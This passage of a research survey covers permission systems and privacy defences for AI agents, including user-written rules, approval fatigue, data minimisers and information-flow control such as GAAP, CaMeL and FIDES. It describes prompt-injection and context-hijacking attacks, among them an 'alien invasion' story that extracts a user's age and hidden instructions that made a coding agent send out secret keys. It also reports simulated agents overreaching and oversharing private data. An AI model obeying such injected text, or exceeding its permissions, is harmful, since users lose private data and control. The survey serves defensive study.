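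Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, which is the more important error for a user, and blocked 4% that it should have let through. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the model's confidence fell below the threshold for just 3 of the 120 tools. Those referrals also raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model was also inconsistent on hard cases: when it labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed.

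The model labels each tool without checking individual calls, so a "send message" tool has the same label whether the message reads "still available" or contains a home address. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to act as a security boundary on its own.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Even with perfect labels, user-written rules might not protect people. To test this, Yan fixed the labels by hand and recruited US adults who did not work in the software industry, 113 of whom remained after exclusions. Each supervised the same imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to go beyond anything the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading the user's bank transactions.

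Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions beforehand and could allow each one or refer it to the participant. It referred ten, including all seven that overreached, so in practice participants here also made every decision about overreach. Participants in the third group first set a rule for each of the four consequences. Five of the 18 actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

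| | Approving each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including set-up | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in every group. The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person but did not reliably save time, because people had to set them up. That set-up time would matter less over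 a longer period.

The rules protected people so little mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for every rule. In total, the 35 participants faced 245 attempts at overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, of which participants denied 66 and approved 133. Those approvals account for most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

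The approval rate may be high partly because more permissive participants answered more of the prompts. Someone who sets "never" for private data gets no prompt about private messages. This can't explain the whole result, because the share of overreach blocked includes everything the "never" rules stopped, and it was still the lowest of the three. People who had written rules may have assumed that any request that reached them had already passed a check, but the experiment can't show why they approved more often.

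Recruitment was also irregular, because Yan first assigned people to groups at random and then recruited more for the rules group alone. The original random sample, with only 16 people in that group, gave a similar result, with gaps of 25.0 and 19.0 points.

The clearest missed opportunity to use "never" was for access to private data. Every such action in the simulated day overreached, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate action. Ten participants chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". They could not have known in advance that every action would overreach, and a person who expects to need an exception has good reason to avoid "never". More specific rules might help, such as one for messages to a particular person. Yan suggests that a system could propose such a rule after several approvals and let the user confirm it, but did not test the idea.

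### Approval, consent and fatigue

A participant who read "Read your private messages" and pressed "Allow" came closer to consent than Robb did when he chose "always allow", because the request was specific and arrived at the moment of use. The 133 approvals were therefore not all failures. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's goals did not require it, but people can welcome help they did not request. When the assistant asked 31 rule-writers whether it could phone the airport to confirm the flight, all of them said yes, and the call seems harmless.

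Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" was later prompted to approve the corresponding overreach, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have stopped reading carefully. The click is recorded as permission either way, but only a change of mind would be informed agreement.

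The simulation cannot show which is more common, because the bank transactions were fictional, nobody paid for the insurance, and the session lasted about 11 minutes. People might be more careful with their own messages and money, but less careful after months of prompts. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules either, because the groups also differed in when they decided and how many prompts they saw. Participants reported similarly high control under all three designs, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the difference in protection.

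Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission requests after seeing too many. According to tianpan.co (2026), Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts, and has named approval fatigue as a consequence. Most of these requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are inattentive. It does mean that a harmful request would arrive among many harmless ones.

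For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with agents and then surveyed 115. Participants said that whether they approved an action depended on how risky and wide-ranging it was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. How closely they checked requests varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect tiredness. They also point out that a refusal can mean "not this command" or "not this whole approach", and an agent that acts only on the narrower meaning will try another command to the same end.

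### Letting a model answer for the user

If prompts wear people out, a model could learn to answer some of them. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing permission assistants and compared six, which involve the user to different degrees, across three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and AI help could reduce the mental effort of deciding, but no assistant was best in every setting. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that a rule suited to one case sometimes did not fit a later one.

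Brigham and colleagues found user input valuable in *Janus*, using simulated users that are as attentive as their designers make them. *Janus* can show how much good answers help a system, but measuring how often people give such answers requires human participants. Its findings therefore need not conflict with Yan's study, in which participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that their own rules sent back to them.

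Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict which data people would share with an AI assistant. They described tasks for a future assistant, such as retrieving tax records, to 205 participants in the US. For each piece of data, participants chose to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. A language model then predicted each person's choices from their earlier ones, their background and attitudes, and the choices of people who had answered similarly.

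The model's predictions were right 85.1% of the time. A program that always said yes would have been right about 69% of the time, since participants had granted that share of the requests in the test. The model wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only where it was confident, but that was about a quarter of requests, and the user would have to answer the rest. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, and a record of one to four tasks added 10.8 points.

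These results also cover only the easier decisions. Wu and colleagues tested the model on "always" and "never" answers and left out one-off answers, which made up more than half of participants' answers about data that a task needed. One-off answers resemble the "ask" rules that Yan's participants preferred, so it is unclear whether the method can predict the cases people want to decide individually. People whose choices varied between areas of life were also hard to predict. For one participant, who shared freely in travel and health but refused in finance and shopping, accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance.

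A prediction can also be accurate but bad for the user. Nearly all the participants (97%) shared unnecessary data at least once. When they mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A model trained on such choices learns to overshare on the person's behalf, and one trained on tired users' approvals would also learn to approve carelessly.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty with smartphone apps in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*. They gave a language model a short statement of the user's attitude to privacy, written by the user, instead of a history of choices. They collected 307 statements and 14,682 decisions. Without a statement, the model's decisions matched those of the majority of participants on up to 86% of the tasks, but matched some individuals' decisions as little as 27% of the time. Adding the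 statement improved agreement for many individuals, particularly the most privacy-conscious, and reduced it for others. Strictly following people's stated preferences could also make decisions less safe, because users tended to grant too much access.

When a participant and the model disagreed, Groschupp and colleagues showed the participant the model's decision with its reasons and asked again. Participants then preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. Some had probably overlooked something on their first attempt, but others may just have been persuaded by the explanation, so the figure doesn't show that the model was right in half of the disputes. The experiment also assumed that no app would try to trick the model, which isn't a safe assumption for an agent exposed to prompt injection.

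## Limiting what the agent sees

A data minimiser selects only the data that the task agent needs for its task. The agent cannot give away an address it has never received, so a careless approval or a wrong prediction exposes less.

### Choosing the data before the conversation

The design began with AirGapAgent, a personal assistant that Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, built from two language models. It works in four steps:

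1. The user states a task, such as booking a table for dinner, and a general preference, such as sharing only what the task needs.
2. The first model, the minimiser, goes through the user's stored data field by field, gives a reason for releasing or withholding each field, and outputs the ones it would release.
3. The second model, the task agent, receives the task and the released fields, and only then talks to the restaurant.
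4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the task agent cannot supply it, and the request goes to the user.

The minimiser, which never receives the outsider's question *q*, computes *M*(*t*, *U*) = *U*min, where *t* is the task and *U* is all the user's data. The task agent then computes its answer from *q*, *t* and *U*min.

That order matters because an outsider can lie about the situation, which Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking. In one of their examples, the restaurant's message claims that aliens are invading and the user must reveal their age to save the Earth. A model concluded that sharing the age was appropriate. Sharing medical details with a doctor is appropriate, so an attacker only has to convince the agent that it is talking to one. A minimiser that read the message before choosing the data could be deceived in the same way.

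To test the design, Bagdasarian and colleagues invented 20 people with 26 data fields each and had an outsider ask for one field at a time during eight tasks. The table gives results for an easier subset of 20 fields and six tasks. "Simple" means a single model that holds all the data and has instructions to protect it.

| Model and design | Private data protected, ordinary questions | Private data protected, under attack | Relevant data shared, ordinary questions |
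|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, simple | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini Ultra, AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4, simple | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4, AirGapAgent | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

The minimiser improved privacy mainly under attack, and made little difference when outsiders asked honestly. It also lowered usefulness by about ten points with Gemini Ultra. On the full set of fields and tasks, Gemini Ultra's protection under attack was 93.2%, but it fell to 84.2% when the agent answered in its own words instead of choosing from a list. The 84.2% probably understates the protection, because the scoring counted any answer except a refusal as a leak, even a wrong guess. For example, the minimiser always withheld pet ownership when it should have, yet the agent scored only 30% on that field.

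Other features of the test make the design look better. Gemini Ultra also labelled which information was private, although people checked the labels. Each attacker could ask only one question. Current models may be better than those of 2024 at resisting an attack based on a story about an alien invasion, with or without a minimiser.

The structure guarantees that an outsider can extract no more than the selected data, but the minimiser may select the wrong data. The guarantee also depends on the user's stored data being trustworthy. That is a reasonable assumption for a list of fields such as name and age, but a minimiser that reads an inbox is still reading messages written by outsiders.

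If unexpected requests go to the user, the user may approve ones they should refuse. A doctor's office may have a good reason to ask about exercise, and only the user can release that field. But an attacker can also write a request that persuades the user, and participants in Yan's study often approved overreach when asked.

A later design, *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), adds control over incoming messages. As Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, the firewalls make outgoing user data less specific and restrict incoming messages to a structure suited to the task. For example, a form with fields only for date, time and party size would leave no place for an unrelated claim.

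### A restaurant booking, field by field

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for two on Friday at seven. Bagdasarian and colleagues treat a name and phone number as appropriate for such a task, and health conditions as inappropriate except for allergies and dietary restrictions. One sensible set of choices, which goes into more detail than their test, would be:

| Stored data | What the task agent gets | What a stricter filter would break |
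|---|---|---|
| Name | Surname | The restaurant has no name for the booking |
| Phone number | The number | The restaurant cannot report a problem |
| Friday's calendar | "Free from 6:30 to 10" | The agent cannot accept a table at 7:30 |
| Allergies: peanuts, pollen | "Peanut allergy" | The kitchen does not know about a danger |
| Medications | Nothing | Nothing |
| Home address | Nothing | Nothing |
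| Religion | Nothing, or "no pork" if the user wants it mentioned | The restaurant may offer an unsuitable set menu |
| Payment card | Nothing until the user approves a deposit | The booking fails if a deposit is compulsory |

A restaurant needs to know about the peanut allergy, which a filter that blocks all health data would hide. Releasing the whole field would also reveal the pollen allergy, which the restaurant has no use for. Half the rows need something between releasing a field and withholding it, but AirGapAgent's minimiser makes only a yes-or-no choice for each field.

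Even at that level, the minimiser made mistakes with everyday fields. Across all eight tasks, it withheld social security numbers and medications every time it should have, but it withheld an unneeded name only 63% of the time, an age 50% and weekly exercise hours 40%. One field can also reveal another. For example, an email address often contains a name, from which the agent can guess the user's gender.

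### Keep, abstract or remove

If the assistant books through a website, it reads a screen instead of a list of fields. Many agents read the screen through the accessibility tree, a text description of every button, box and message, originally made for screen readers. The tree may include a notification with a login code or the title of an unrelated tab. Agents often send the whole tree to a remote model, and so to the company that runs it.

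Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, put a minimiser on the user's own device to edit the tree before it leaves. A specialised model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. Sensitivity, *s*, measures how much harm disclosure could do, whatever the task. Necessity, *n*, measures how much the current task needs the element. A fixed rule then applies:

- If *n* is below 1, remove the element.
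- If *n* is at least 1 and *s* is at least 5, abstract it, which means keeping the element but replacing its sensitive content with a placeholder.
- If *n* is at least 1 and *s* is below 5, keep it unchanged.

In the restaurant example, Minim should remove the notification, keep the "Reserve" button, and keep the phone number box but mask the number already in it. The agent can still press the button or find the box, but it could not read the number out to someone.

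During training, Yu and colleagues penalised mistakes about necessity most heavily where disclosure would be least justified. They multiplied each error by 1 + λ(*s*/10)(1 − *n*/10), where λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. The multiplier is 1 + λ for a login code with *s* = 10 and *n* = 0, and 1 for anything the task fully needs.

Minim was tested on 662 screen-and-task pairs drawn from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, with invented passwords, codes and notifications added. Compared with sending the full screen, it withheld 89.9% of irrelevant sensitive content, with longer and more sensitive elements counting for more. It passed on about 12% of all elements, including 94.9% of those the task needed and 99.3% of the needed buttons and input boxes. It withheld more than 99.9% of the added secrets, so nearly all the remaining leakage came from other content on the pages.

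Minim let through 10.1% of the irrelevant sensitive content. General-purpose models that Yu and colleagues prompted to produce the same scores let through 19.4% to 31.2%. Ranking elements by necessity alone and keeping the top fifth let through 20.3%, though some of Minim's advantage over that ranking may come from keeping fewer elements.

An over-strict filter can remove elements the agent needs. When every element that Minim would have replaced with a placeholder was removed instead, the share of needed buttons and boxes that survived fell from 99.3% to 96.5%, while leakage barely improved, from 10.1% to 9.9%. The losses included address forms and boxes for login codes, and a missing box can stop a booking. Leaving the same elements unmasked also hardly changed the leakage figure, but that figure counts only irrelevant content, and placeholders mostly protect content the task needs. The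 test is therefore a poor measure of how much privacy the placeholders add.

These scores measure which elements survive, not whether an agent finishes the task. Yu and colleagues assume the remote company is curious but does not attack, and they leave out prompt injection and individually harmless details that add up over many steps.

### Asking who may read a document

AirGapAgent and Minim both rely on a model to judge what a task needs. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) instead gives this decision to a fixed program that controls which documents an assistant can retrieve.

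Suppose a doctor asks a clinic's AI assistant about a patient. The system finds possibly relevant documents, and the program checks each one's label before the assistant receives any content. The label states the document's sensitivity category and which roles may read it. For a medical record, the program also checks that the doctor is assigned to that patient, and it denies access unless every condition is met. A person or institution with authority over the records writes the labels and the assignments. The access decision does not depend on how the request is worded, so a persuasive story cannot change it.

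Privacy Conductor also doesn't take the doctor's purpose into account. Each label covers a whole document, so a question about blood pressure could bring back an entire record. Privacy Conductor limits what a person may see through the assistant, but a minimiser would still have to cut that down to what is needed to answer the question.

Thornton and colleagues paired 24 invented staff members and patients with 105 invented documents, which gave 2,520 possible requests. The program followed the written policy on all of them, allowing 259 and denying 2,261. This only confirms that the code was correct. The more informative experiment replaced the human-written labels with labels from a language model and ran the same program again. Thornton and colleagues tried six models, one of them in two settings. Four of the results were:

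| Model that wrote the labels | Correct category | Correct list of readers | Requests wrongly allowed | Requests wrongly denied | Decisions that varied over five labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |

The models were fairly good at recognising what a document contained and much worse at listing who should read it. Thornton and colleagues argue that a better model would not solve this, because the document does not contain the answer. For example, a model can find a diagnosis in the text, but the clinic decides whether nurses may read it. Taking a majority vote over five labellings did not reliably help.

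One person's labels served as the correct answers, so a second person might agree with the models on some of the "errors". The last column avoids this problem because it compares each model only with itself. Some of the variation it shows may come from random sampling, which Thornton and colleagues could not switch off for every model.

The models were also tested on 214 cases based on court decisions under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate model's judgements matched the courts' decisions in 87.8% of cases, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

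This is strong evidence for having people write access rules where an institution can do it. This approach is harder to apply to a personal mailbox, since nobody will label 20,000 emails by hand. Bagdasarian and colleagues chose a model instead, arguing that fixed lists cannot keep up with new kinds of data and new situations. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive labels and an accountable person could approve the lists of readers, but they have not tested this.

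### Why the minimum is hard to find

Kochar and colleagues list three problems that make minimisation harder for agents than for ordinary software, crediting a 2026 report from Google.

The first, which they call the semantic boundary problem, is that a task in ordinary language, such as "sort out dinner on Friday", does not list the data it needs the way an online form does. Bagdasarian and colleagues measured the effect by giving AirGapAgent only the general area of a task, such as "recommendation", instead of the task itself. Average protection against ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For film recommendations it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%, but for booking a table it fell only from 99.8% to 96.6%. A minimiser may therefore need to ask what the user means before it selects any data.

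The second problem is irrelevant data in the agent's context window. Some of it comes from the user's own request, which a tool that minimises stored data does not filter. In an example from *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The agent sends the centre's name and street address to a weather service that needs only the city.

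Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to three models, the newest from 2024. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary private data. Instructions to protect privacy, with examples, reduced that share to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. When a user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks in the email.

Their remedy is a second minimiser, placed between the task agent and the tool, that rewrites each call. It can delete a value, generalise it, shorten it or replace it with a harmless one. For example, the cancer centre's address becomes "New York, NY", and the weather service still works. On 307 calls from the three models, this cut a score for unnecessary exposure by 81% to 92%. But the rewriter can only remove what it detects. In Li and Xu's benchmark, its standard version detected fewer than half of the direct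 identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. An optional language-analysis component raised the share to 74%.

Tools still receive more access than they use. An agent often can't predict at the start what it will need, so a developer may connect a whole calendar just so the agent can check one evening. Agents also choose broad tools when narrow ones would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which six of 11 agents picked a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases.

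Showing the agent how much access each tool has makes it somewhat less likely to choose a more powerful tool than it needs. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), this information cut premature choices of powerful tools by half to two-thirds on the larger models. Most models then tried the ordinary tools first but still used the powerful ones when the ordinary ones failed. If the agent must never read the whole calendar, for example, the permission layer has to withhold the tool that can read it.

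### Necessary and appropriate are different tests

AirGapAgent, Minim and Privacy Conductor each turn contextual integrity into a condition that a computer can check to decide whether information may pass. AirGapAgent uses an instruction such as "share only what the task needs", Minim uses a necessity score, and Privacy Conductor uses a role together with an assignment to the patient.

In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that work on language models often borrows the vocabulary of contextual integrity without its substance. They say that applying the theory requires defining privacy as appropriate flow, judging flows by the norms of a social context, describing each flow with all five parameters, and examining whether the norms are legitimate. Most of the nine earlier studies they reviewed, including AirGapAgent among the nine, described flows with all five parameters, but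 none drew on real social norms or examined their legitimacy. The studies used substitutes such as laws, survey answers or the needs of a task.

On this view, AirGapAgent performs data minimisation, which Nissenbaum distinguishes from contextual integrity. The two can lead to different decisions about what to tell the restaurant. Mentioning that the dinner is an anniversary is appropriate, even though the booking doesn't require it. The restaurant may need to know about a guest's allergy, but the guest might have told the user in confidence, and the minimiser uses only the user's preferences.

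Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge the gap, calling the definition of privacy norms an open problem and using simple instructions instead. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to the claim that such systems protect privacy as the theory defines it, but they don't consider the systems useless. AirGapAgent's figures still show that withholding data defeats a particular attack. However, a protection score of 97% measures agreement with model-generated labels, one of which marked the user's holiday preferences as appropriate to share with a job recruiter.

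Privacy Conductor came later and meets part of the criticism, because a responsible authority supplies the norm and no model has to guess it. But an authority's rules can also differ from what people consider appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal but still violate the stranger's privacy. Thornton and colleagues accept this limit and treat whether a policy is good as separate from whether the program enforces it.

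## Tracking private data after the agent has read it

A data minimiser and a list of permitted readers both act before the agent receives any data, so they cannot stop an agent that rightly holds a phone number for a booking from sending it to the wrong person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer security researchers, analyses a real attack on the coding agent Claude Code that exploited this limitation. Hidden instructions led the agent to read secret keys from a file and send them out through a network command that needed no approval. Reading the file and running the command were both ordinary steps, and the harm came from moving data from one to the other.

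Information-flow control governs how private data moves after the agent has read it. It labels the data and carries the labels through each step, so the permission layer can block a forbidden disclosure even after the agent has summarised the data or mixed it with other data.

### How labels combine

Suppose an agent produces a result *z* from two inputs, *x* and *y*. Each has a set of labels *L* that names the private items it may contain or derive from. The result takes the labels of both:

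*L*(*z*) = *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*)

If *P*(*ℓ*) is the set of recipients who may have item *ℓ*, the permission layer applies this test before sending *z* to a recipient *r*:

allow(*z*, *r*) if and only if *r* ∈ *P*(*ℓ*) for every *ℓ* in *L*(*z*)

For example, a traveller lets her sister and a tour operator see her flight dates, and lets the tour operator and the airline see her passport number. If an agent writes a trip summary from both items, only the tour operator may receive it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same answer with labels that list who may read each item. Only people on every item's list may read a result that combines several items.

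The test doesn't depend on the wording of the summary. A filter that searches outgoing text for the passport number would miss one with the digits spelled out as words, but the summary would still carry the passport label. For the same reason, the test is often stricter than it needs to be. A language model mixes everything in its context window, and nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs shaped a particular sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats a model's output as carrying the labels of all its inputs. Even "Your trip looks fine" would carry the passport label if the model had seen the passport number.

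An agent can also reveal a fact through its choice of action. If it orders a special meal only for users with diabetes, the order reveals the diagnosis without mentioning it. To catch this, a system has to add the diagnosis label to every step that depends on that choice.

### Inside GAAP

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to personal assistants that reach outside services through MCP. Its system, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), is designed for an attacker who may see everything the model receives and control everything the model writes. GAAP therefore treats the company that runs the model as another outside party, which gets private data only with the user's permission.

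The model writes a plan, a numbered list of tool calls and if-statements, and never calls a tool directly. A line in the plan can refer to another line's result without containing it, as in "email the result of line 1 to the address from line 2". A small interpreter runs the plan and carries the labels from line to line, using no language model to make its decisions. Four components determine which labels it attaches and which disclosures it allows.

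**The private data store** holds items such as a date of birth under plain names. The model sees the names, and the interpreter fetches the values and labels each one with its name. If the agent attached the labels, it could mark a Social Security number as a date of birth, and GAAP would check the wrong permission. The user confirms every new entry. An optional search tool can suggest values from the user's files, but the user must let the model provider see the matching files.

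Each entry in **the permission database** records "allow" or "deny" for sharing one item with one outside party. The database starts empty. When no entry covers a disclosure, GAAP pauses, asks the user and saves the answer, unless the user chooses to share "just once". A saved answer applies to later tasks and to other tools that send data to the same party. The user can revoke it at any time.

**Tool annotations** describe who receives the data in a call and which of the values sent may be returned later. MCP descriptions cover how to call a tool but usually omit this information. When an agent emails scores from a feedback file, annotations let GAAP ask about sharing that one file with one address, instead of sharing the whole file system with everyone the email service can reach. An annotation for a restaurant's ordering tool can also state that the reply will list the food but never the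 password.

**The disclosure log** records which item went to which outside party, when, and in which call. When the agent later gets data from that party, GAAP checks the log and adds to that data the labels of everything the party might be returning.

### From check-in to a friend's inbox

Stanley and colleagues illustrate the log with the example of a flight check-in, where the airline asks for the user's full name, date of birth, passport number and rewards number.

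1. The user asks the agent to check in. The model writes a plan that looks up the four items by name and passes them to the airline's check-in tool.
2. GAAP finds no permission for the airline to have any of them, so it asks. The user agrees, and GAAP saves four permissions.
3. The interpreter makes the call, and GAAP adds four entries to the disclosure log.
4. Some days later, the user asks the agent to get the confirmation from the airline and email it to a friend. The new plan never looks up the passport number.
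5. The confirmation arrives with a label of its own, "airline confirmation". GAAP finds the four earlier disclosures in the log and adds their labels too.
6. Before sending the email, GAAP checks whether the friend may have each labelled item. The permission for the passport number names only the airline, so GAAP stops and asks.

Without the log, GAAP would still have prompted the user for permission to share the confirmation, but the user would have had to remember that it might include a passport number.

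GAAP doesn't check whether the confirmation contains the number, so it asks the same question either way. If the airline never returns the number, an annotation could specify that the confirmation doesn't contain it. Having a model delete the number first wouldn't help, because GAAP gives a model's output all the labels of its input. Removing the label would require a redaction tool with an annotation that people trust.

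If the user answers with an ordinary "yes", that also creates a standing rule that the friend may have the passport number in future emails, even if this confirmation never contained it. Answering "just once" is safer here, but the user will be asked again next time.

### How GAAP performed

For the privacy test, Stanley and colleagues assembled 20 tasks with 48 tools, including ordering food, finding a meeting time across time zones and filling in part of a tax form. They tried seven disclosure attacks on every task. Some planted misleading text in files or listings that the agent would read, and others began with the attacker's text already in the conversation. The comparison included an unprotected agent, a model that judged each tool call, and Conseca, in which a model writes a policy for each task.

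| System | Attacks that succeeded on at least one task | Tasks completed, compared with the unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 7 of 7 | – |
| Model as judge | 5 of 7 | 1 fewer |
| Conseca | 5 of 7 | The same |
| GAAP | 0 of 7 | 2 fewer |

GAAP's perfect score is expected from its design, because the interpreter checks each disclosure whatever the attacker gets the model to write. The test is useful mainly as evidence that the code follows the design. It is also smaller than its 140 combinations of task and attack make it seem, because two of the attacks could work on only 2 of the 20 tasks, and the most widely applicable one could work on 18.

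The privacy test left out the other systems that track labels. Stanley and colleagues say that one of these, CaMeL, would have needed the private data in its prompt and its permissions set in advance. The results therefore support using labels over relying on a model's judgement, but they do not show how GAAP compares with the systems most like it. None of the seven attacks involved trying to get data out through a service that had received it earlier, so they did not test the disclosure log's role in the check-in example.

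GAAP's task success was about the same as the unprotected agent's on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, and 10% lower on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks require more adaptation. The researchers approved every disclosure in both benchmarks, so these results measure the effect of planning ahead but not of refusals. They did check permissions on their own 20 tasks, and no task failed because of a refused request.

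Planning ahead caused failures in about 4% of tasks. In one, the plan prohibited repeating a checkout, presumably to avoid paying twice. The shop then required a one-time code and a second attempt, and the agent gave up. Planning also takes more time and money because the model writes branches that never run. GAAP took 188 seconds per task on average, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent, and running both benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25.

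In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task. Without saved permissions, it would have asked 3.8. One early task produced 57 requests without saved permissions and 7 with them. Eighty of the tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers may have applied more often than they would in ordinary use. Conseca asked only 0.2 questions per task because its model often judged disclosures safe without asking. GAAP guarantees that disclosures match the user's answers, so it is only as protective as those answers, and Yan's participants often approved overreach.

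### CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA

The three best-known alternatives to GAAP were built mainly to stop prompt injection. Besides marking data as private, they mark it as trusted or untrusted, and a result counts as untrusted if any of its inputs was. A payment tool can then reject an account number that came from a stranger's email.

In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into code before any outside data arrives. A second model reads untrusted text but cannot change the code. Each value carries a record of its origin and its permitted recipients, and every tool has a policy that uses these records. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) point out that the protection therefore depends on many separately written policies being correct and complete. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also finds that the restricted form of Python CaMeL uses for its plans keeps features that make information flow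 hard to analyse in advance.

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, lets the agent adapt to what it finds. It puts untrusted tool results into variables, which the planning model can pass along without reading. The model may open a variable, but its context then counts as untrusted and some tools become unavailable. The planning model can also ask an isolated model a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. A policy can restrict that answer less than free text, because one bit leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

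*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES and tells the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse, or vouch for, a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no equivalent for private data. They prefer to ask the user about each disclosure because the decision to release private data depends so much on the situation.

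| | CaMeL | FIDES | PRUDENTIA | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | The developer, in advance | The developer, in advance | The developer, with exceptions approved by the user | The user, by answering questions |
| Can the agent revise its plan after seeing results? | No | Yes, but reading untrusted data limits later actions | Yes, and the user can lift that limit by endorsing data | Yes, if the user lets the model see the results, whose labels then stay on |
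| Do decisions last beyond the task? | No | No | No | Yes, along with the record of disclosures |
| What people must trust | The user's request, the planning model, tools, labels and policies | The same | The same | The interpreter, annotations and the user's answers |

Stanley and colleagues supply much of this comparison and naturally chose features that GAAP has. A developer's fixed policy applies to every task, but the other three have no way to remember a user's decision or carry labels into the next task. GAAP has no trust labels, so it cannot refuse the stranger's account number based on who supplied it.

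The policy checks in FIDES matter as much as its hidden variables. On AgentDojo, 152 injected instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. In the published algorithm, ordinary code compares each tool call with the policy before running it. This doesn't match the objection in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) that FIDES leaves enforcement to a language model, which an attacker can confuse.

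Label checks greatly reduced task success, at least with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When Costa and colleagues added them to an ordinary agent, its success on the benchmark's messaging tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. FIDES with checks reached 47.6%.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such figures leave out a benefit, since an agent with labels needs to ask a person only when it cannot show that an action is safe. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. These gains concern security approvals, and a person might still want to check an action that complies with the policy but is based on the model's misunderstanding.

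### When labels spread

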